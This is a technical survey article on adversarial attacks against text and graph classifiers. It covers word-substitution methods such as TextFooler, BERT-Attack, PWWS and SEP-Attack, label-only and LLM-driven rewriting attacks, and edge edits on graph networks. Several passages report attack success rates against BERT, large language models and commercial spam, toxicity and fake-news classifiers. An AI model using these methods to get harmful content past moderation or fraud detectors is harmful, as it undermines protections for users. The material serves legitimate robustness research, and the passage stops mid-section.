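# Adversarial attacks on text and graph classifiers: word substitutions and edge edits

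## Why words and links cannot be attacked like pixels

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. A spam filter does this with emails, and a fraud detector may do it with the accounts in a payment network. An adversarial attack alters an input to make the classifier err. The altered input counts as an adversarial example only if the correct class has not changed. For example, a scathing film review should still read as scathing after an attacker replaces two words with synonyms. Researchers often disagree about whether a given edit meets that condition.

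Two research groups demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters in 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2013 two other groups independently found an effective way to compute such examples from a model's gradient, the list of rates at which its output changes as each input number changes. Much of the work that followed dealt with images, but a vast proportion of models take discrete input, according to Ebrahimi's University of Oregon thesis, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*. Discrete input consists of separate options with nothing in between, such as the words of a text or the links of a graph.

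### What the attacker may do and know

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack alters the data on which a model will be trained. Rules limit the attacker in both cases. The budget is the maximum number of edits allowed, and the perturbation set contains every altered input that the rules permit.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. This is a strong assumption, which Vassilev and colleagues justify mainly as a way to test systems against the worst case. In a query attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a probability for every class or just the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, and then tries the result on the target.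 In an adaptive attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the defence and designs the attack to beat it. On November 9, 2026, NIST opened a draft successor to the taxonomy for comment (NIST, 2026). The draft concentrates on AI agents but still sorts attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Attackers outside the laboratory may not need any of these techniques. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector for which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation. Laboratory attacks therefore measure how far a model can fail rather than how often it fails in use.

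The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. If a model classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those, the success rate is 50% and accuracy drops from 90% to 45%.

### The attack on images

An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers $x$, one for each pixel and colour channel. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is high when a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the right class $y$ a low probability. Training lowers the loss by changing $\theta$. The attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and raises the loss by changing $x$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

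$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes, typically all those that move each pixel value by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

Each part of the formula relies on a property of pixels. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases slightly, and pixel values can change by such small amounts. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction, up or down. Since the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker gains most by changing every value by the full $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This raises the loss by approximately $\alpha$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so many changes too small to see can add up to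 a large effect. The approximation is good because $\alpha$ is small and the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step.

The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel value outside its permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. The result is still an image, because any brightness within the range is valid. Image files usually store 256 levels per colour, which is fine enough for small steps. The limit on each pixel also approximates visual similarity. If a person cannot see the change, the right answer has presumably stayed the same.

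Projected gradient descent (PGD) is reliable and takes little computation. Mądry and colleagues took five images of digits and everyday objects and restarted the attack on each from 100,000 random points. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, so the team conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

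### How text and graphs reach a model

A tokeniser first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) writes this lookup as a matrix product. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary $V$, the matrix $H$ has $|V|$ rows and $n$ columns. Each column has a 1 in the row of the token at that position and zeros elsewhere. The columns of a second matrix $W$ are the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, so the model's numerical input is $WH$.

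The computation after this product is continuous, so a white-box attacker can compute a gradient for each embedding. But the attacker controls only $H$, where replacing a token moves the single 1 in its column to another row. Changing a character can be more disruptive, because a misspelt word may be missing from the vocabulary. The tokeniser then breaks it into several fragments, which also changes the number of columns. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) lists discreteness, the constraints of meaning and this sensitivity to tokenisation among the features that distinguish language from images.

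A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. The model receives the links as an adjacency matrix $A$, in which $A_{uv}$ is 1 if nodes $u$ and $v$ share a link and 0 otherwise. A second matrix $X$ holds the features of each node. In Cora, a common benchmark graph of scientific papers, the links are citations, and each paper has 1,433 features that record which words occur in it. The task is to sort the papers into seven classes, given labels for only a few.

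A graph neural network (GNN) does this by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The standard version is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Each of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the current numbers for every node, starting with $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ is $A$ with a link added from each node to itself, and $\tilde{D}$ contains the number of links each node then has. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that the model learns, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each node takes a weighted average over itself and its neighbours. A neighbour's weight is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes'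 link counts. With two layers, a prediction depends on nodes up to two links away.

A false link can carry more weight than any genuine one. Suppose a node has three links and each of its neighbours also has three. Counting self-links, every count is 4, so the node gives itself and each neighbour a weight of $1/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 0.25$. An attacker then connects it to a node that had only one link. The target's count rises to 5 and the new neighbour's to 3. The weight of each old neighbour falls to $1/\sqrt{5 \times 4} \approx 0.22$, while the new neighbour gets $1/\sqrt{5 \times 3} \approx 0.26$.

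Averaging over neighbours helps when the graph has homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) reports that 81% of Cora's links join papers of the same class, and that a paper has 3.9 links on average. One false citation to a paper from another field would therefore make up about a fifth of a typical paper's neighbourhood.

### Four differences from images

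**Words and links cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.** A link is either present or absent, and swapping one token for another changes the embedding by at least some minimum distance. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distances between the 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using the largest difference in any one coordinate. The two closest tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The study proved properties of the model for embedding changes of 0.001 to 0.002, which is at most 7% of the distance between the two closest tokens, so these proofs do not cover any word substitutions.

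**Following the gradient typically produces embeddings that match no real token.** An attacker could run PGD on the embeddings anyway and then replace each result with the nearest real token, but small changes tend to vanish in that conversion. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), one PGD step on the embeddings substantially altered the model's internal representation, yet the nearest tokens were still the original ones. Embeddings optimised more strongly can lose their effect instead. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) optimised an embedding until it disrupted a reasoning model, but the effect disappeared once the embedding moved to the nearest real tokens. The move was consistently larger than the error the attack could tolerate. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) had already observed that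 altered embeddings typically match no word in the dictionary.

Links raise the same difficulty. Following the gradient may mean increasing an entry of $A$ from 0 to 0.1, but an attacker cannot add a tenth of a citation. It may also mean increasing an entry that is already 1. An attacker can change an entry from 0 to 1, but the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point and can give a very inaccurate estimate of the effect of a change that large. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) makes this objection for words, since even synonyms may have embeddings that lie far apart.

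**There is no agreed way to measure how much an edit changes a text's meaning.** Counting edits is unreliable because inserting "not" can reverse a review, while replacing twenty words with careful synonyms may leave its verdict unchanged. Distance between embeddings is also unreliable. Models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words occur, so words with opposite meanings but similar contexts, such as "cheap" and "expensive", can end up close together. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, adds that such an embedding space has only one point for each token, even if the token has several senses, so a replacement often fits the wrong sense. Attackers can do better with embeddings adjusted so that only synonyms lie close together, but the problem of multiple senses remains.

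Nobody can check a large graph by eye, as Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. They limited the number of edits and required the altered graph to keep certain statistics of the original, such as the distribution of links per node. These conditions make an attack harder to notice, but in a citation graph they do not establish that a paper still belongs to the same field after its links are changed.

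**Editing one node can change the prediction for another.** This difference from images applies to graphs but not to text. To make a trained image classifier misclassify a photograph, an attacker has to alter that photograph. A GCN also uses a node's neighbours to compute its prediction, so Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target node, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can edit. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the classification of an account outside the fraudster's control. They call this an influencer attack, and an attack that edits only the target a direct attack. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) applies the influencer attack to sensors, altering the readings of a limited number of influencer nodes to cause errors in the model's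 output for a target.

The same coupling makes evasion and poisoning hard to separate. In a task like Cora, the nodes to classify are already in the graph during training, with their features and links but not their labels. If the owner retrains the model after an attacker adds a false citation, that citation is part of both the test input and the training data. Zügner and colleagues therefore regard an attack on a fixed model as the simpler and less realistic case. Attacking a model that will be retrained is harder because the attacker must anticipate how each edit will change the learned parameters.

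### The search problem and its size

Despite these differences, attacks on text and on graphs share one mathematical form. With the model held fixed, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{x' \in P_m(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

where the perturbation set $P_m(x)$ contains every input that the attacker can reach from $x$ with at most $m$ permitted edits. The loss $L$ can be any score that rises as the attacker gets closer to success.

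For text, Lei and colleagues give each word up to $k$ options: the word itself and a candidate set of at most $k-1$ replacements. An attack is then a list with one number per word, where 0 leaves the word alone, and at most $m$ entries may differ from 0. The attacker maximises the probability of a chosen wrong class. For graphs, Zügner and colleagues maximise the gap between the log-probability of the best wrong class and that of the old class. Their budget $\Delta$ counts flipped features and flipped links together:

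$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

The difficulty is the number of combinations. Lei and colleagues set $k$ to 15, which gives each word 14 alternatives, and allowed changes to 20% of the words. For a 100-word text, there are about $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 positions and $14^{20} \approx 8.4 \times 10^{22}$ ways to fill them, or about $4.5 \times 10^{43}$ variants with exactly 20 changes. Testing a billion variants per second would take about $10^{27}$ years.

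Cora has 2,708 nodes. *GraphIP-Bench* reports 5,278 distinct links between them, while Kipf and Welling listed 5,429. There are $2{,}708 \times 2{,}707 / 2 = 3{,}665{,}278$ possible links, and the attacker may flip any of them by removing an existing link or adding a missing one. Limiting the attack to links that touch one target node leaves 2,707 possible flips, which makes the search easier, but less than one might expect.

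| Exact number of edits | 100-word text, 14 alternatives per word | Cora, any link | Cora, links of one target node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 3,665,278 | 2,707 |
| 2 | 970,200 | 6.7 × 10¹² | 3,662,571 |
| 5 | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 5.5 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 20 | 4.5 × 10⁴³ | 7.9 × 10¹¹² | 1.7 × 10⁵⁰ |

Lei and colleagues proved that the general text problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to find numbers in a list that add up to a given total, and it holds even for some convex classifiers. *MEMSAD* (2026) attributes the hardness to discreteness. It considers a network that turns text into embeddings for a search system. An attacker who can choose any embedding can find the optimum in polynomial time within a region where the network is linear, but the problem becomes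 NP-hard when the attacker has to choose actual tokens.

These results concern finding the best attack in the worst case. An attacker needs only one variant that the model gets wrong, and there may be many, so methods that don't guarantee the optimum can still succeed. An attacker who can query the model can use greedy search, trying edits one at a time and keeping whichever raises the loss most. The result is guaranteed to be near-optimal if the loss is submodular, meaning that an edit helps less the more edits are already in place. An attacker with access to gradients can use them to rank all possible edits and then test only the most promising ones on the model. The attacker can also relax the problem by replacing each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1, taking gradient steps on those numbers, and converting them back into whole edits at the end.

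## Replacing words by querying the model

A word-substitution attack keeps the search manageable by handling one word at a time. The attacker lists candidate replacements for each word, discards unsuitable ones, ranks the words by importance, and replaces them in that order until the model's label changes. In the standard version, the attacker queries the model and uses the probability it gives each class.

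TextAttack, a software library that Morris and colleagues released in 2020, builds every such attack from four components, which Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) explain in *Searching for a Search Method*. A goal function defines success, for example any change of label. A transformation generates altered texts, such as copies with one word swapped for a synonym. Constraints reject the copies that differ too much from the original, and a search method determines which of the remaining texts to try. The transformation and the constraints together define the perturbation set.

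### How TextFooler works

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, which later studies treat as the standard baseline. Its most prominent target was BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters in the version tested. Researchers fine-tune BERT for a task by training it further on labelled examples.

TextFooler first measures how much each word matters to the prediction. It deletes word $w_i$ from the text $X$, submits the shortened text $X_{\setminus w_i}$ and records the drop in the probability $F_Y$ of the correct class $Y$:

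$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If the deletion changes the predicted label to another class $\bar{Y}$, the score also includes the rise in that class's probability, $F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)$. This moves words whose deletion alone changes the label to the top of the ranking. TextFooler then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

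TextFooler takes the highest-ranked word and looks up the 50 nearest words in an embedding space tuned for synonyms. It keeps those whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.) It then drops any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the old and new sentences into embeddings. If these are not similar enough, it rejects the candidate. Jin and colleagues describe comparing the new sentence with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the version already altered by earlier substitutions, which would let small shifts in meaning accumulate.

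TextFooler submits the surviving versions to the target model. If any of them change the label, it returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct class, if any do, and moves to the next word. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label.

### A short review, step by step

Suppose a model gives the review "slow start but a wonderful and moving film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The scores in this example are invented. Deleting each word in turn gives the following results.

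| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| start | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| but | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| wonderful | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| and | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| moving | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Removing "wonderful" changes the label to negative, so its importance is $(0.90 - 0.45) + (0.55 - 0.10) = 0.90$. The attack skips the stop words ("but", "a" and "and") and targets the other words in the order "wonderful", "moving", "film", "start", "slow".

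The candidate set for "wonderful" contains "miracle", "glamorous", "marvellous", "fantastic" and "wondrous". The part-of-speech filter removes "miracle", a noun, and the sentence filter removes "glamorous". The model gives the three remaining versions probabilities of 0.88, 0.93 and 0.66. None of them flips the label, so the attack keeps "wondrous", which has the lowest probability, and goes to the next word.

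For "moving", the filters remove "relocation" and "shifting". The probability falls to 0.57 with "touching", 0.46 with "affecting" and 0.41 with "stirring". Both "affecting" and "stirring" change the model's prediction to "negative". "Stirring" lowers the probability more, but the version with "affecting" is closer to the original sentence (0.93 against 0.90), so the attack returns "slow start but a wondrous and affecting film". It has changed two of eight words and used 15 queries: one for the original review, eight for the deletions and six for the replacements.

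### What it did to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The success rates below follow from their accuracy figures.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
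| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

These figures measure changes in the model's label, on the assumption that the correct label stayed the same. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, since TextFooler tests the deletion of each word once and then tries a limited number of candidates for each word it replaces. The attack could easily make the fake-news detector label a genuine article fake, but making it label a fake article genuine was much harder.

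Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by choosing words at random instead, while changing the same share of each text. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR and from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG's News. Removing the sentence filter lowered accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2% and cut the average number of queries from 166 to 131, but the altered texts were less similar to the originals.

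### Where the candidates come from

Even embeddings tuned for synonyms produce poor candidates. When Jin and colleagues switched off the sentence filter, their attack replaced "place" with "mise" in one review and "expressive" with "diction" in another. With the filter on, it used "spot" and "affective" instead.

PWWS, which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, takes its candidate replacements from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. These sets exclude words that appear in similar contexts but differ in meaning. However, a word with several senses belongs to several sets, so some candidates may not fit the sense used in the text.

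Two attacks from 2020, BERT-Attack and BAE, get their candidates from a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. BERT itself is such a model, so an attacker can use one copy of BERT to attack another. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, set out the procedure for BERT-Attack. The attacker hides word $i$ and computes

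$$P(w' \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}, \text{blank}, w_{i+1}, \ldots, w_n)$$

for every word $w'$ in the vocabulary. The most probable words become the candidates. The attack filters them for similarity and then replaces words in order of importance, as TextFooler does. BAE can also insert new words.

Candidates of this kind usually fit the grammar, but the formula does not favour words that mean the same as the hidden one. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, give examples in which BAE turned "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of filmmaking into "a short" one and replaced "tears" with "greed". *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports success rates above 90% for another context-based attack, which left its targets less accurate than TextFooler did. It also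 notes that some of the attack's candidates were not synonyms.

Masked language models are useful in languages without large synonym dictionaries. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attacked sentiment classifiers for Bangla. BAE, which uses a masked language model to choose replacement words, reached a success rate of 54.2%. Word substitution worked better than paraphrasing whole sentences or translating them into English and back.

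### Ways to search

TextFooler examines very few of the possible altered texts because it decides at the start the order in which to replace words and never revisits a choice. Other methods examine more texts and make more queries.

Full **greedy search** tests every permitted replacement again after each edit. For a text of $W$ words with $T$ replacements each, the number of queries grows with $W^2T$, compared with $WT$ for an attack that ranks the words once. **Beam search** keeps the best $b$ altered texts after each round instead of one, which multiplies the number of queries by $b$. An edit that looks second-best at first can then stay in the search and be combined with a better one later.

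PWWS ranks words once, but its score takes more queries to compute. The score is the effect of hiding a word multiplied by the largest effect of any replacement for that word, so the attack has to test every candidate replacement before it changes the first word.

**The genetic algorithm** of Alzantot and colleagues (2018) keeps a population of altered texts, 60 in the implementation that Yoo and colleagues used. In each round it picks pairs of parents, favouring those closest to fooling the model, and mixes the words of each pair to create a child. It then replaces one randomly chosen word in the child with the most damaging candidate. It runs for up to 20 rounds.

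**Particle swarm optimisation**, which Zang and colleagues applied to text in 2020, also uses a population. Each member tries replacements at every position and adopts one of the results by a random draw. The algorithm then mixes each member with its own best version so far and the best version found by any member. This method needs the most queries because it tests every position for every member.

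### Comparing search methods on equal terms

Most papers that proposed a new search method also changed the candidates or the filters. Jin and colleagues, for example, reported that TextFooler succeeded against 95.8% of examples in a test of reasoning about sentence pairs, compared with 70.0% for the genetic algorithm. But the two attacks used different filters, so the gap could come from the perturbation set as well as the search.

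Yoo and colleagues ran every search method on the same three perturbation sets, with no limit on queries. They based the sets on synonym-tuned embeddings, WordNet and HowNet (a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning). The table shows the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Search method | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
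| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Ranking as in PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Full greedy search | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
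| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

The perturbation set affected the success rate more than the search method did. Switching from embeddings to HowNet raised the success rate of deletion ranking by 58 percentage points, while the best and worst methods within any column are at most 24 points apart.

Beam search and particle swarm had the highest success rates, but particle swarm needed about six times as many queries on average for a success rate only 1.2% higher. The genetic algorithm made more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons but had a higher success rate in only one. Beam search also changed the fewest words. With the embedding candidates on Yelp, it changed 3.2% of each text, compared with 6.9% for deletion ranking. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for short texts, and ranking the words once for long texts or when queries are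 limited.

Their results also qualify what Jin and colleagues found about random order. In the table, a random order is only slightly less successful than deletion ranking on two of the three sets. But Yoo and colleagues let the random attack continue through the whole text, while Jin and colleagues allowed it no more changes than TextFooler had made. Ranking is therefore most useful when the attacker can make only a few edits.

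The success rate depends heavily on the filters, as the two studies show. TextFooler fooled BERT on 93% of the Yelp reviews that BERT had classified correctly. The later study used the same ranking and the same type of embeddings, but it required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and applied a different, strict test to the whole text. Its success rate was 33.7%. On MR the figures are 87% and 17.0%. A success rate is therefore weak evidence about a model unless the perturbation set is known.

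### Attacks with fewer queries or less information

TextFooler is still used. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for graph models, applies it, PWWS and BAE to the texts attached to nodes. But thousands of queries can be expensive, and many nearly identical inputs may reveal the attacker. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) aims to reduce the queries needed for ranking words, which takes one query per word before the attacker replaces anything.

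Many services return only a label. The attacker then learns nothing from a deletion that leaves the label unchanged, so the TextFooler score is useless. Attackers often replace words at random until the label flips, then undo or improve as many changes as possible while keeping the wrong label.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that such attacks still search too greedily, because once they replace a word they do not return to it. In the invented review above, "fantastic" might have worked better than "wondrous" alongside some replacement for "moving", but TextFooler would never go back to try it. LBA returns repeatedly to the words changed at the start and proposes random synonyms for them. It uses a weighted random draw to decide whether to query the model with each proposal. The weight is higher for texts that read well and stay close to the original, and for positions where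 changes have often produced the wrong label before. The attack outperformed earlier label-only methods on six models, including GPT-4o.

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, start from the original text instead. Their attack looks for a small set of words $S$ that holds the prediction in place. It estimates

$$p_S = \Pr\left(f(z) = f(x)\right)$$

where $z$ is a copy of the text $x$ in which the words in $S$ stay fixed and random other words are hidden. In the fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" was not quite enough to preserve the label, but keeping "great" and "character" was. The attack then replaces those words with synonyms. It builds the set one word at a time and spends most of its queries on the options that are hardest to tell apart. With 100 queries it fooled BERT on 47.5% of MR sentences but only 9.7% of the much longer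 Yelp reviews.

The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) recommends evolutionary search for discrete problems in which the attacker can query the model but has no gradients. In GAversary, a genetic algorithm by Singh and colleagues, each member of the population is a list of positions and replacement words. The attack uses up to four words on either side of a position to estimate a suitable embedding, then takes the words nearest to that embedding as candidates. It reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE reduced it to 36.5%. However, GAversary changed more words than BAE (20.7% against 13.7%) and made about twice as many queries (133 against 63).

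This does not establish that evolution is the better search method, because GAversary has no part-of-speech or similarity filter and its perturbation set is therefore larger than BAE's. Yoo and colleagues warned about this kind of comparison. Chen (2026), in *OASIS*, instead uses evolution to search for a sequence of existing attacks, then reuses that sequence on new datasets and models.

### Transferring attacks from several surrogates

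An attacker who trains a surrogate model can query it without limit, but word substitutions that fool the surrogate often fail to fool the target. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an LSTM, an older type of neural network, BERT classified 87.9% of them correctly.

SEP-Attack, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, attacks several surrogates at once. Against BERT, the surrogates were two related models (ALBERT and RoBERTa), an LSTM and a convolutional network. The attack tries to lower their combined confidence in the correct class $y$:

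$$\delta(X, y, \mathbf{w}) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \left( M_n(X, y) - \max_{y' \ne y} M_n(X, y') \right)$$

Here $M_n(X, y)$ is the probability that surrogate $n$ assigns to class $y$, and $w_n$ is its weight. Nobody knows in advance which surrogate most resembles the target, so the attack uses four sets of weights, chosen to be as unlike each other as possible.

For each set of weights, SEP-Attack ranks the words by the effect of deleting each one and replaces them with whichever synonyms lower $\delta$ most. It deliberately exceeds its limit of 0.15 on distance from the original text, going up to 0.20. It then restores original words, starting with those that weaken the attack least, until the distance is back below the limit. This corrects some of the mistakes in the ranking. After ten rounds for each set of weights, it selects the ten texts most likely to transfer, which are those that still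 work on the surrogates after a further synonym swap. The attacker submits them to the target and succeeds if any of them causes an error.

With these ten queries, SEP-Attack fooled BERT on 58.8% of AG's News texts, 70.2% of MR sentences, 93.0% of Yelp reviews and 99.1% of IMDB reviews. TextFooler, with 100 queries, fooled it on 18.8%, 47.1%, 14.8% and 7.1%. The limit especially disadvantages TextFooler on long texts, since 100 queries are too few even to rank the words of an average IMDB review. In tests on 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack also succeeded 64.1% of the time against Alibaba Cloud's commercial service and 75.3% against Google Cloud's.

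The varied weights contributed little on AG's News, where random weights still reached 57.3%. An earlier attack that ran TextFooler on an ensemble reached 12.7% there, so most of the improvement must come from other parts of the method, such as the cycle of overshooting and restoring.

### Language models as attackers

A large language model can classify text without fine-tuning if the prompt describes the task (zero-shot classification). It can also write adversarial text. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Dynamic Deceptor that assigns language models four roles. One model explains why the target gave its answer, a second turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite, a third writes it, and a fourth scores its similarity to the original. If the target still answers correctly or the similarity is too low, the attack uses this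 feedback in another round, for at most eight rounds in total. The attack can restructure whole sentences, so its perturbation set is far larger than TextFooler's.

The targets were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, and the tasks were to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. When GPT-4o attacked itself, success rates ranged from 47% (on one of two spam datasets) to 97% (on hate speech). They ranged from 61% to 100% when Llama attacked itself, and from 48% to 93% when GPT-4o attacked Llama. An attack on GPT-4o cost about 7 cents per text. PromptAttack, an earlier method that asks a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases without such feedback, succeeded at most 1.2% of the time.

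Some of these successes may not be adversarial examples, because the rewriting may have changed the correct label. Sultana and colleagues read the rewrites and found that hateful and toxic comments had often become less aggressive. Spam messages had lost their links and phone numbers, although a spammer could put those back. Some rewritten news claims contained invented scenarios but still received high similarity scores.

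### Whether larger models resist better

Larger models are often harder to fool after fine-tuning, but the advantage varies, and large models used zero-shot can be easier to fool than BERT. Liang and colleagues made the clearest comparison by running PivotAttack with 100 queries against several models. Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 14 times as many parameters as BERT.

| Dataset | BERT, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-1.5B, zero-shot | Gemma 3, zero-shot |
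|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.7% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| Amazon | 15.5% | 6.5% | 21.8% | 34.9% |
| SST-2 | 30.6% | 29.6% | 52.6% | 54.6% |
| MR | 47.5% | 32.1% | 44.1% | 62.2% |
| Yahoo | 39.7% | 46.2% | 93.5% | 88.7% |

Fine-tuned Qwen resisted the attack better than BERT on four of the five datasets, though by only one point on SST-2. Fine-tuning made a larger difference than model size on most datasets. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model was easier to fool on all five, and the attack succeeded twice as often on Yahoo.

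SEP-Attack also had less success against larger models. On AG's News it succeeded 38.7% of the time against Llama-3-8B and 32.3% against GPT-3.5, compared with 58.8% against BERT. But two of the surrogates used against BERT were closely related to it, which would help the attack transfer to BERT in particular. On Yelp the attack still succeeded about 65% of the time against each of the larger models.

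Gidatkar and colleagues report much stronger resistance, with attack success rates of 0% against RoBERTa and Flan-T5. However, the RoBERTa figure comes from only seven attacked texts. Even if the true success rate were 30%, all seven attacks would fail about 8% of the time.

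## Greedy search and when it is close to optimal

Greedy attacks such as TextFooler, which commit to one edit at a time, often succeed, but a high success rate does not show how much more a perfect search would have achieved within the same limit on edits. In 2019, Lei and colleagues argued that attacks on two simplified text classifiers are submodular, which would make greedy search provably close to optimal. Their argument holds for one classifier, but for the other it holds only in a much narrower case than their theorem covers.

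### An attack as a function of a set

Lei and colleagues describe an attack by the set $S$ of word positions that the attacker may change:

$$f(S) = \max_{\mathrm{supp}(l) \subseteq S} C_y\left(V(T_l(x))\right)$$

The list $l$ has one number per word, as before, and $\mathrm{supp}(l)$ is the set of positions it changes. $T_l(x)$ is the altered text, $V$ turns its words into embeddings, and $C_y$ is the classifier's output for the wrong class $y$ that the attacker wants. So $f(S)$ is the highest output the attacker can reach by changing only the words at positions in $S$. The attacker wants the set $S$ of at most $m$ positions that maximizes $f(S)$. Adding a position to $S$ can never lower $f(S)$, because the attacker can leave that word unchanged.

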